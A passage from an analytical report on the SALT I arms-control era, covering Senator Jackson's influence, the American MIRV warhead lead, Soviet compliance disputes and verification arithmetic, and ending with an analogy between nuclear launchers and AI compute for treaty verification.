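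But the Senate's vote does not prove that Wright was right about the reason. Many senators had spent the summer listening to the explanation, and a senator could understand the warhead lead and still vote with Jackson because he expected it to shrink. The roll call does not show how many voted for that reason and how many found the administration's case too complicated.

### The removal of the negotiators

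Jackson and his allies also blamed the agreement's negotiators. William Van Cleave, a witness at one of Jackson's hearings, called the American approach to arms control "politically naive" compared with the Soviet one, according to the Senate transcript. Schneider repeated a joke that officials of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency felt obliged to disarm the United States because its name was in the agency's title.

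Several of those officials soon left. Gerard Smith stopped leading both the agency and the delegation at the start of 1973. Fred Iklé took over the agency, and U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat, took over the delegation. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny replaced Royal Allison as the representative of the Joint Chiefs, and Raymond Garthoff lost his place in the talks.

Jackson's influence is clearest in Rowny's case. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the Secretary of Defense's office, says Nixon gave Jackson the "unusual privilege" of selecting Rowny.

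The evidence about Garthoff is only suggestive. Nixon signed the joint resolution on the morning of 30 September, beginning his remarks at 10:05. By 10:34 he had finished a meeting with Kissinger and Jackson in the Oval Office. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's log of that meeting lists Garthoff as a subject, followed by "possible firing", "timing" and "1972 election". It also lists leaks, the New York Times reporter John Finney, and Rowny's qualifications. Another log from the same day lists Jackson, the agency and Garthoff together. Neither log records who suggested dismissing Garthoff or what Nixon decided.

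Jackson returned on 13 December for a 40-minute meeting, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 822-11*. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* shows that they discussed his recommendations for the agency, cuts to its staff and budget, the choice of a chief negotiator, and disloyal officials. One entry reads "McGovernites", meaning supporters of George McGovern, whom Nixon had just defeated.

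These records make it very likely that Jackson helped shape the new team, but they do not establish that Nixon removed officials in return for Jackson's support on SALT. The amendment was already law when the three men met on 30 September, and Nixon had his own reasons for wanting changes, since he had distrusted Smith and the arms control bureaucracy throughout the talks. He also wanted Jackson's cooperation on other business. At that meeting they also discussed a separate Jackson amendment that would tie Soviet trade to Jewish emigration, and when Jackson should introduce it.

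Blaming Smith and Garthoff for the unequal limits made little sense, because Kissinger had settled the final numbers himself. He kept his job and became Secretary of State the following year.

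## How long did the American warhead lead last, and what replaced the bargain?

In March 1973 the National Security Council met to decide what the new delegation should seek in SALT II, the talks on a permanent treaty. Jackson had warned that technology could not substitute for numbers, and several people at the meeting now shared his worry. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger said that in SALT I "we agreed to give the Soviets quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage," but that within ten years the Soviet Union could fit its larger force with MIRVs. Rogers said that if the United States accepted a Soviet advantage in throw-weight, it would always have to stay ahead in technology. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, thought it would have to do that. Vice President Agnew preferred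 to assume that the American lead would not last.

### The forecasts

In 1969 the American arms control agency forecast that each SS-9 would carry eight warheads by 1978. With that many, 400 of these missiles could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force, about three for every silo. Kieninger quotes a memorandum in which Laurence Lynn told Kissinger that this prospect made a MIRV ban "look good". Three years later Kissinger promised senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the Interim Agreement.

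At the March 1973 meeting, CIA director James Schlesinger reported that the Soviet Union had still not tested a MIRV. He expected tests soon, deployment at least two and a half years after the first test, and a large force by the early 1980s. He said Soviet ICBMs could in theory carry about 12,000 warheads with American technology. He thought they would more likely carry 12 on each large missile and three on each small one, which comes to about 7,000.

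### The Soviet MIRVs arrive

Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs that summer, according to Kieninger, and had the first missiles in place much sooner than Schlesinger expected. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, dates the first deployment to 1974. His figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. For 1974, they list ten SS-18s, the successor to the SS-9, with eight warheads each. The SS-19, with six warheads, and the SS-17, with four, followed in 1975.

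Kissinger told reporters in November 1974 that the Soviets "have not even begun to MIRV their missiles yet", according to the White House's *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger* (1974). The first ten SS-18s may have entered service at the end of the year, or American intelligence may have missed them.

The 1969 forecast was right about the number of warheads on each large missile but wrong about the number of missiles. In 1978 the Soviet Union had 146 MIRVed SS-18s carrying about 1,200 warheads. It never had 400 such missiles, because the Interim Agreement had frozen the number of heavy launchers. But the lighter missiles made up the difference. By Podvig's figures, all three types carried about 2,650 warheads in 1978 and 3,740 in 1979, so the Soviet Union passed 3,200 within about a year of the forecast date. The forecast's biggest error was predicting that the warheads would be accurate.

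The table below combines Moorer's figures for the American force with Podvig's for Soviet ICBMs. It counts each warhead in a cluster separately. The American figures after 1976 assume that the force planned for that year stayed the same. The Soviet figures for 1972 assume one warhead on each launcher the CIA counted that October. For later years, the table assumes 950 Soviet submarine launchers with one warhead each. The last row shows how many warheads those launchers would have needed to carry, on average, for the Soviet total to match the American one. The numbers of improved SS-17s in 1981 and 1983 come from Podvig's totals.

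| Missile warheads (estimates) | 1972 | 1977 | 1981 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs | 1,514 | 2,154 | 2,154 | 2,154 |
| American submarine missiles | 3,952 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 5,440 |
| **American total** | **5,466** | **7,594** | **7,594** | **7,594** |
| Soviet ICBMs | 1,527 | 3,836 | 6,098 | 6,400 |
| Soviet submarine missiles, at one each | 516 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| **Soviet total, on that assumption** | **2,043** | **4,786** | **7,048** | **7,350** |
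| Warheads per Soviet submarine launcher needed for equality | 7.6 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

### Which lead ended when?

The United States was the only country with MIRVs for about four years, from June 1970 until 1974. This monopoly ended roughly three years before the Interim Agreement was due to expire.

The American lead in total warheads lasted longer. When the agreement expired in October 1977, the Soviet Union would have needed an average of four warheads on every submarine missile to match the American total. Moorer had said in 1973 that no Soviet submarine missile in service carried more than one. Podvig also writes that the United States kept its advantage in total strategic warheads, which include bombs and missiles on aircraft. Kissinger's forecast to the senators was therefore correct.

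But most of the remaining lead was at sea. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM warheads in 1975 or 1976, depending on whether a cluster counts as three warheads or one. By 1983 the Soviet Union needed an average of only 1.3 warheads on each submarine missile to match the American total for all missiles, so the American lead in missile warheads was probably very small or gone. The United States still led in bombers.

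Podvig reports that a 1974 American intelligence estimate projected up to 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s. Kieninger repeats this projection in arguing that the American gamble was self-defeating, but the Soviet force reached less than half that number. Soviet planners had aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads by the early 1980s and intended to stay at that level.

Washington worried most about warheads that could destroy missile silos. The United States had few of them in 1972, since most of its warheads were on Poseidon submarines. By the late 1970s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have more than enough to destroy the American silos.

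### Were American silos really vulnerable?

Critics of SALT II warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s. In a common version of the argument, which Podvig quotes, the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. The United States would then have lost the weapons best able to attack Soviet silos. If it retaliated against Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. A president who foresaw this might give way in a crisis, even if nobody fired a missile.

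The argument depended on Soviet accuracy. In 1974 American intelligence estimated the CEP of the new Soviet missiles at about 470 metres. In 1976 a panel of outside critics known as Team B challenged this figure, and later estimates were about 400 metres. The Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles in October 1977, and American analysts estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

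Kataev's papers give much worse figures. The first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of 650 to 700 metres, and Soviet planners put the improved versions at 350 to 400 metres. Accuracy in a real attack may have been even worse, since the missiles would have flown 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, compared with about 6,300 in the tests.

These differences greatly affect the results of the CEP formula. If a warhead with a CEP of 375 metres had a 40 percent chance of destroying a given silo, the same warhead with a CEP of 250 metres would have a 68 percent chance. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 1,000 such silos, about 360 silos would survive with the larger CEP and about 100 with the smaller one.

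In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and predicted that this would rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig recalculated the Soviet capability from the archival accuracies, yields and missile numbers, and found that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the level American analysts thought it had reached a decade earlier. It decided only in 1983 to develop its first missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres, and they did not enter service until the late 1980s.

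Podvig also says that the Soviet force never had the ability to destroy most Minuteman missiles. This fits the 1980s better than 1991, when by his own comparison the capability had reached roughly the level estimated for 1981. Either way, the Soviet force did not have this ability when the critics said it would.

Soviet silos were also much weaker than the Americans believed. In 1979 about 40 percent of them could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch, and the strongest were built for 1,500. American estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000. Podvig calculates that about 300 of the roughly 1,400 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike that year. If he is right, the United States still led in the ability to destroy silos at a time when it feared it had fallen behind.

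His evidence about Soviet intentions is less conclusive. He argues that the build-up was meant for retaliation, since the Soviet Union spent heavily on hardened silos, mobile missiles and early warning, and abandoned a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate. But he acknowledges that better accuracy was a main goal of the improved missiles. American planners could not have ruled out an attempt to threaten Minuteman, even though they overestimated its success.

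The fear helped win support for the MX, a new American ICBM, and for the Trident II submarine missile. It also affected the negotiations, because every American proposal after 1972 had to deal with the warheads that Soviet missiles might soon carry.

### Trying to freeze Soviet MIRVs

Everyone at the March 1973 meeting wanted equality, Kissinger said, but they had not settled what should be equal. Equality could apply to launchers and warheads, or to the ability to strike first, to retaliate, or to destroy the other society. He saw two broad choices. The United States could seek equal launchers and throw-weight, or it could again let the Soviet Union have more of both in exchange for an American advantage in MIRVs.

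The second choice required a limit on Soviet MIRVs, and Kissinger thought the United States had perhaps a year and a half to get one before Soviet tests made it impossible to verify. Moorer told Nixon that a one-year halt in testing would hurt the Soviet Union more, because the United States had no MIRV tests due that year. Kissinger doubted that Moscow would accept limits on its new missiles while American MIRV programmes continued, unless Washington made very large concessions.

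In May 1973 Kissinger visited Brezhnev at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting estate, and proposed a freeze that would have stopped tests of MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had already deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused, and Nixon did not raise the idea when he met Brezhnev in Washington the following month. By August, Kieninger reports, Kissinger was privately calling the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward."

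The freeze resembled the American offer of April 1970, which would also have stopped testing once American engineers had nearly finished theirs. In 1970 the United States could at least have offered not to deploy its own MIRVs, but by 1973 it had hundreds in its silos and submarines and did not intend to remove them.

### More launchers for more MIRVs

In March 1974 Kissinger offered Brezhnev a trade of "offsetting asymmetries," in which the Soviet Union would keep its larger total of launchers and the United States would be allowed more missiles with MIRVs. The trade would have put the American half of the 1972 bargain in writing.

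Brezhnev told Kissinger on 25 March, "We have developed a MIRV", according to the Office of the Historian's record of their talk. Brezhnev no longer needed to accept a large American advantage in a weapon the Soviet Union could now build. Kieninger writes that the initiative failed because Brezhnev insisted on equal limits on MIRVs.

In a later conversation with Nixon, also published by the Office of the Historian, Brezhnev recalled, however, that he had suggested 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. He was therefore willing to accept an American margin of only 10 percent in MIRVed missiles, while the Soviet margin in launchers would have remained 38 percent. The 100 extra American missiles would have carried about 1,000 warheads if all were Poseidons, or 300 if all were Minuteman IIIs.

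The American government could not agree on an acceptable figure either. Some officials wanted to hold the Soviet Union to 360 MIRVed ICBMs, Kissinger recalled in Time, and Washington considered Brezhnev's 1,000 missiles intolerable. The Soviet Union later exceeded that number. Kissinger blamed the failure partly on a divided government and a president weakened by Watergate, though he conceded he could not prove a normal presidency would have done better.

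### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

Gerald Ford, who replaced Nixon in August 1974, met Brezhnev at Vladivostok that November. They agreed on equal aggregates. Each side could have a total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers, with considerable freedom to choose the mix, and could equip 1,320 of its missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for forward-based systems. According to the terms in the Ford Presidential Library, the Interim Agreement would stay in force until October 1977, and the new limits would then run to the end of 1985.

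Kissinger explained to reporters at Vladivostok why equal numbers had replaced the trade. In July the two governments had still been discussing an extension of two or three years, and he had found it very hard to calculate how many extra warheads made up for a given number of extra launchers. The extension would also have expired around 1979, just as the Soviet MIRV programme matured and the United States prepared to deploy Trident and the B-1, so each country would have spent those years preparing for the agreement to end. Both therefore turned to a ten-year agreement, but unequal limits they could accept for five years were much harder to accept for ten.

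Equal ceilings were simpler, though not very restrictive. By Kissinger's March 1973 totals, the Soviet Union would have to retire about 100 launchers or bombers, while the United States had room for another 140, even counting 110 mothballed bombers. The ceiling on MIRVs was well above what either side had deployed. The United States planned only 1,046 MIRVed missiles, and the Soviet Union was just beginning.

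The ceilings also did not equalize the number of warheads. Kissinger acknowledged that warhead numbers could differ because the limit applied to missiles. A Soviet SS-18 with eight warheads counted the same as a Minuteman III with three. The agreement placed no general limit on throw-weight, and the Soviet Union could keep its heavy missiles, up to the old limit on their number.

### How much of this was Jackson's doing?

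Jackson's amendment had asked for equality in a future treaty. The Vladivostok agreement provided it in the form he preferred, counting intercontinental weapons and leaving out aircraft based abroad. When a reporter asked whether Jackson would accept the agreement, Kissinger said it would meet many of the senator's past criticisms. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT II documents calls Jackson "a constant thorn in the side" of the White House.

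But the White House was still offering unequal limits in 1974, almost two years after the amendment became law. It could do so partly because it was proposing a short extension of the Interim Agreement rather than a long new treaty, in which Jackson could make unequal limits very difficult. Kissinger told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that "Jackson alone we could handle", according to a record from the Office of the Historian.

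Other reasons for equality had little to do with Jackson. At the March 1973 meeting Kissinger argued that foreign governments would take a large gap in delivery vehicles as a sign of American inferiority. The most important reason was that the Soviet Union now had MIRVs, so the United States had less to offset the larger number of Soviet launchers. Jackson probably ensured that a long treaty would have equal totals, but the Soviet MIRVs did more to end the option of unequal ones.

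Jackson also could not have secured Brezhnev's concession on forward-based systems, and without it Moscow might not have accepted equal totals. Kieninger thinks Brezhnev may have wanted to help Ford against American critics of détente. If so, Jackson's pressure may have helped indirectly by giving Moscow a reason to compromise.

### From Vladivostok to SALT II

The two governments expected to finish the treaty in 1975, but disagreed over the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles. President Jimmy Carter then sought deeper cuts, and Brezhnev resisted abandoning the terms he had settled with Ford. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the following limits.

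| Limit for each side | Vladivostok, 1974 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles in SALT II | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles alone | 1,320 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | No separate limit | 820 |
| Warheads on an ICBM | No limit | The number already tested, or ten on one new type |
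| Warheads on a submarine missile | No limit | 14 |

SALT II therefore limited the number of warheads on each missile, which the 1972 agreement had not done, but it still allowed a very large Soviet force. The Soviet Union could have put ten warheads on each of its 308 heavy missiles and six on each of the 512 SS-19s that the treaty left room for, giving it 6,152 warheads on MIRVed ICBMs. In 1983 it had about 5,360. This supports Podvig's view that Soviet plans and factories limited the build-up more than the treaty did.

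The treaty met strong opposition in the Senate, where 19 members signed a letter listing their concerns. Carter withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on it.

### Kissinger's second thoughts

At the March 1973 meeting Kissinger recalled that Nixon had rejected limits on American MIRVs four years earlier, and called this "a very wise decision". He had changed his mind by 3 December 1974, when he told reporters at a background briefing soon after Vladivostok that he wished he "had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes this remark and his 1979 Senate testimony that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs if they could have avoided them.

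In 1983 he went further, writing in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach" by restoring the advantage of striking first. He said the administration had gone ahead with MIRVs because they were its only funded response to the Soviet missile build-up, because it doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten Minuteman, and because the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban.

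The claim about hints is hard to accept. In his memoirs, Dobrynin recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. According to Arms Control Wonk, Kissinger also warned Nixon in July 1970 that American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. His regret is better evidence that he came to dislike the result than that nobody foresaw it.

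The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* argues that Kissinger's scepticism and demands for amendments in 1979 also helped to slow the ratification of SALT II, a partial remedy, even though the treaty built on the Vladivostok terms.

Kissinger may have been too hard on himself about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. By 1983 he thought events had made the administration's early doubts out of date, but Kataev's papers suggest that those doubts were closer to the truth than the intelligence estimates that replaced them.

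## Did the American lead make Soviet violations easier to tolerate?

Between 1973 and 1979 the United States questioned several Soviet practices under the 1972 agreements but never withdrew over any of them. Other reasons explain most of what American officials did, though their country's large lead in warheads may have made small breaches easier to overlook. The officials did judge Soviet conduct by its effect on the strategic balance, but they did not write in their published accounts of the disputes that the warhead lead made them more lenient.

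### The joint commission

The two governments took most of their complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, which first met in Geneva on 30 May 1973. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met at least twice a year, and either side could ask for an extra session. The commission could settle a complaint only if both sides agreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes testimony from the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim, and a State Department report on each dispute.

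In Washington, an interagency group reviewed the intelligence on each suspicious activity, and the President decided whether to raise it. The commission's proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this privacy helped the two sides clear up ambiguous cases before outsiders declared that the agreements were collapsing.

The commission spent most of its time working out procedures and only a small part on complaints. According to Buchheim, the Soviets insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received. One Soviet complaint concerned 177 American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, out of use since the 1960s. Many were privately owned by then, and Senator Frank Church said that one in Idaho held pesticides and other poisons.

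### The SS-19

The most important dispute over the Interim Agreement concerned the Soviet SS-19, a missile that probably broke no rule. Article II banned converting launchers from light to heavy ICBMs but did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the United States declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light ICBM as heavy. The largest light ICBM was then the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of about 69 cubic metres. The SS-19, which replaced it, had a volume of about 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), but its silo stayed within the agreed limit on enlargement.

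The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the commission until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that analysts had needed time to measure the missile's volume. Graybeal added that officials had also disagreed about how to approach the issue.

The Soviets replied that the agreement limited launchers rather than missiles, and that negotiators had settled the question in 1972. In April 1975 the two sides left the dispute to the SALT II talks. The SALT II treaty separated light from heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight. It classed the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile, so the Soviet Union kept it.

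*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critic's paper, accuses Soviet negotiators of deception in May 1972. But the Americans had some warning about the SS-19, at least. Graybeal testified that a Soviet adviser had told an American adviser that a larger missile was coming. He said the limit on silos was meant to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and that "no one should have dreamed that it solved the SS-19 problem."

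But Kissinger had given Congress a more reassuring account. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) points out that he told members in June 1972 that verifiable criteria supported the ban on converting light missiles into heavy ones. Graybeal recalled a later question on Capitol Hill about whether the SS-19 violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it did not violate the text.

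The Defense Department reached a similar conclusion in a January 1976 paper, which survives with a White House covering note, Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976). The department found no violation in the SS-19 but accused the Soviet Union of "utter disregard" for the American statement and suggested calling the deployment a circumvention. According to the note, President Ford thought the paper might "answer responsible critics."

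### Late dismantling

The Soviet Union clearly broke the rules that required it to retire old launchers as it added new submarine launchers above the base level of 740. It had four months after a new submarine began sea trials to finish dismantling the old launchers, under procedures that the commission drew up and the two foreign ministers signed in July 1974.

The Soviet Union was due to have dismantled 51 launchers by early 1976. Before the United States could complain, it admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 of them and promised to do so by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until then. The State Department report says that the Soviet Union met both conditions, although satellite inspections still found minor departures from the procedures at some sites.

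The columnist Jack Anderson disputed this in September 1979. He wrote that American intelligence had found that the work was not finished until October 1976, and that the Soviet assurance in June was a lie. The published testimony, from which officials deleted classified passages, does not directly address this charge. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work, since a launcher could be unusable before workers completed every required step.

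Graybeal called the delay a "clear violation" of the commission's procedures, which he said were legally binding. But he did not believe that the Soviet Union had exceeded its limit on operational launchers, and McCrory said the CIA had no evidence that it had. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking procedures meant to protect the agreement was at least a technical breach of the agreement, McCrory deferred to the lawyers.

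Critics also counted 64 modern Soviet missile submarines, two more than the ceiling. The Carter administration replied that the extra boats did not count toward the ceiling because they had not yet begun sea trials.

### Hiding things from satellites

Article V banned deliberate concealment but exempted existing construction practices, which left the ban's scope open to dispute. In 1974 American analysts saw a substantial increase in Soviet concealment. The United States complained early the next year, citing activities at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at a missile-defence range, and covers over sections of submarine hulls.

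The Soviets answered that none of these practices broke the agreement and that American shipyards used covers too. By April 1975 the United States had concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment was no longer spreading, so it closed the discussion. Two years later it objected to a large net over a test silo. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied to the net but removed it.

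The United States also faced this charge. From 1973 it placed shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman silos while crews strengthened the silos. It said the shelters were protection against the weather, but the Soviet Union called them deliberate concealment. The United States cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

Some of the ambiguity was useful to the Americans. During tests, missiles radio performance data to the ground, and American stations intercepted these signals. Soviet encryption of them worried critics. Graybeal opposed listing exactly which signals a country must leave readable, because the list would reveal what American intelligence needed, and Soviet engineers could then design around it.

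### How much verification was enough?

In February 1978 the State Department told the Senate that some cheating under SALT II might escape detection, but that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to alter the nuclear balance. This was the standard for "adequate" verification. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, used a similar test in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He supported the treaty after intelligence briefings persuaded him that no militarily significant violation, which he defined as one that could affect the strategic balance, could go undetected.

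The standard depends partly on how large a lead the cheater has to overcome. Suppose the United States leads by M warheads and the Soviet Union secretly adds r warheads a year. The lead disappears after M/r years. If the United States needs D years to discover the cheating and R years to respond, it can act in time when

D + R < M/r

A larger lead gives the leading country more time to detect a violation and respond, while faster cheating gives it less. Better satellites reduce the detection time, D, and a weapons programme that is ready to expand reduces the response time, R.

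The formula treats equality in warheads as the danger point, which is a political judgement. Graybeal told the committee that what counts as adequate depends on what a person thinks deterrence requires. Someone who believes a small surviving force is enough to deter an attack will worry less about monitoring every provision than someone who thinks deterrence is fragile.

The Heritage Foundation warned in 1978 that if the United States ignored each violation too small to change the balance, it might allow a series of violations that together would change it. The foundation also argued that even minor violations revealed how the Soviet Union approached its agreements. Graybeal partly agreed, since he wanted the United States to raise doubtful cases early, before they undermined confidence or encouraged the Soviets to test American will.

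American practice partly addressed this concern. In one case the United States complained that the Soviet Union had inaccurately reported the dismantling of some surplus launchers at a missile-defence test range, even though it thought reactivating them would have had no strategic significance. The United States could complain about a small breach without treating it as a reason to leave the agreement.

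### How many hidden launchers?

By Haig's figures, the United States had 5,900 missile warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union had 3,700. To close that gap, the Soviet Union would have had to build 2,200 secret launchers with one warhead each, more than its entire permitted ICBM force of 1,618. At 200 a year, faster than the Soviet average during its main build-up, this would have taken 11 years. If the Soviet Union had only about 2,000 missile warheads, as the CIA's launcher count suggests, the gap was about 3,900 and closing it would have taken 19.5 years.

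The Soviet Union could not have hidden silos on this scale. It began building some new silos early in 1973, and Nixon raised the issue with Brezhnev that June. If the pattern had continued across the whole ICBM force, there would have been about 150 new silos. Submarines would have been even harder to hide, since 2,200 launch tubes would have required 138 boats with 16 tubes each.

American analysts made mistakes, but these were small compared with the gap. In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to report six submarine launchers above the base level, but it reported 23. The error of 17 launchers was less than 1 percent of 2,200, and the 41 launchers that the Soviet Union dismantled late were about 2 percent.

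Finding a silo was easier than establishing its purpose. The Soviets said the new silos were hardened launch-control posts, and American analysts eventually agreed. But in January 1976 the Defense Department still could not rule out that the silos might later be converted to hold missiles, and the United States did not close the question until 1977.

The table shows how the calculation changes with MIRVs. It uses the gap of 2,200 and assumes that the Soviet Union builds 200 secret launchers a year. The last column shows the result if the Soviet Union converts all 150 possible control silos to hold missiles, whether or not the larger missiles would have fitted.

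| Warheads on each hidden missile | Launchers needed | Years to build them | Share of the gap closed by 150 converted silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 11.0 | 7% |
| 4, as on the SS-17 | 550 | 2.8 | 27% |
| 6, as on the SS-19 | 367 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 8, as on the SS-18 | 275 | 1.4 | 55% |

If the United States had taken a year to discover the cheating and six more years to put new submarines to sea, the submarines would have been ready before the Soviet Union finished 2,200 single-warhead launchers, but not before it finished 367 launchers with six warheads each. The United States could have responded faster by adding warheads to its existing missiles, but those had room for only about 2,500 to 3,000 more.

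The calculation is also less reassuring if the danger is an attack on American silos. The Soviet Union needed only 741 more SS-9s to aim one at each American silo, about a third of the number it needed to match the American warhead total. Hiding 741 large silos would still have been very difficult.

Mobile missiles were easier to hide, but the agreement did not ban them. In 1979 Senator John Glenn cited a press report that the Soviet Union had deployed 40 SS-16s, a type of ICBM that it could make mobile. With one warhead each, these missiles would have reduced the American lead in warheads by less than 2 percent.

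The Soviet Union also had a much easier way to catch up. By replacing 440 single-warhead missiles in existing silos with six-warhead SS-19s, it could add 2,200 warheads without any new launchers. This was legal, although the United States objected to the missile's size. Graybeal doubted that Soviet leaders would sign an agreement they had to break to reach their military goals, and they did not have to break this one to reach them.

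### Did the lead cause the tolerance?

Officials often said that Soviet conduct had not changed the strategic balance. The Defense Department paper that Connor forwarded ended with the claim of "no alteration of the strategic balance", and Buchheim told senators in 1979 that none of the disputed practices had affected it. The American warhead lead was part of that balance, so it probably made these judgements easier to reach. But neither the paper, nor Buchheim's remarks, nor the State Department report gives the lead as a reason for restraint.

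The wording of the agreement explains American tolerance better than the lead in warheads does. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press article, the State Department's 1978 report found that Moscow had fully exploited loopholes but had not clearly violated the agreement. The United States could not enforce its own definition of a heavy missile, regardless of how many warheads it had.

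The wish to protect détente also encouraged restraint. In June 1972 Kissinger warned that a serious challenge to the agreed numbers would threaten the new relationship with Moscow, but carrying out that threat over a few dozen obsolete launchers would have been awkward. *SALT I Revisited* argues that a government eager for arms control will excuse "minor violations" rather than overturn an agreement. Glenn feared the same about SALT II because the administration was spending heavily to promote it. Graybeal disagreed because unresolved complaints would weaken the treaty the administration wanted to preserve.

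The timing only weakly supports the idea that the lead made the United States more patient with Soviet leaders. Nixon questioned Brezhnev about the new silos in 1973, when the Soviet Union had no MIRVs in service. The United States first brought complaints to the commission in early 1975, soon after the first Soviet MIRVs entered service. But the dismantling procedures had taken effect only the previous July, and two of the disputed practices, the SS-19 deployment and the increase in concealment, were also recent.

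Public accusations did become harsher. Melvin Laird, who had defended the 1972 agreement as Defense Secretary, later wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviets were cheating. Graybeal said that Laird had "stretched the facts considerably." By then the American lead was shrinking, but the Senate was also preparing to debate SALT II, which gave both sides of that debate a reason to argue about the Soviet record.

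Officials did not become harsher in the same way. As the lead shrank, they closed the dispute over the control silos and accepted the SS-19 as a light missile in SALT II, though they pressed for a definition that would stop still larger missiles from counting as light. If their tolerance had depended on the size of the lead, they should have fought hardest over the SS-19, because its six warheads were helping to erase that lead.

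## What would play the part of launchers and warheads in AI, and how large is the lead?

In 1972 each side could count the other's launchers from orbit but could not see how many warheads they carried. AI has a similar division. The chips that train and run AI models are physical objects, and most sit in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The methods that turn this computing power, or compute, into a capable model are knowledge, which a satellite cannot photograph. The analogy fits some of the facts better than others.

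### What matches and what does not

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed how states verified nuclear agreements, including SALT I, and applied the lessons to AI training that needs thousands of specialized chips. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on such chips would be no harder than tasks that states had managed in nuclear arms control. The preparation would include ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them.

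Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. They also cite Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, who in 2023 contrasted nuclear weapons, which need large physical infrastructure, with AI, which is digital and can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters.

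Neither work pairs chips with launchers or methods with warheads. This report uses that pairing, and the break-even calculation below, only to compare AI with 1972.

| In 1972 | In AI | Can a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | Chips and data centres | Mostly |
| Warheads per launcher | Algorithmic efficiency | Hardly |
| Total warheads | Effective compute | Only by inference |
| Missile flight tests | Public releases of models | Yes |

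Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute, just as multiplying launchers by warheads per launcher gives total warheads. Baker noted that a treaty's limit on training compute would ideally change over time, because better methods let developers build equally dangerous systems with less compute.

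The analogy is weaker in two ways. Model quality is easier to judge than the contents of a silo because anyone can test a released model, although unreleased models remain hidden. Chips are harder to count than silos because smugglers can move them and companies can rent them from abroad.

Large data centres are the easiest part to count. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the capacity of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures, and data on which chips were available. It puts the site at 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

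### Who has the compute?

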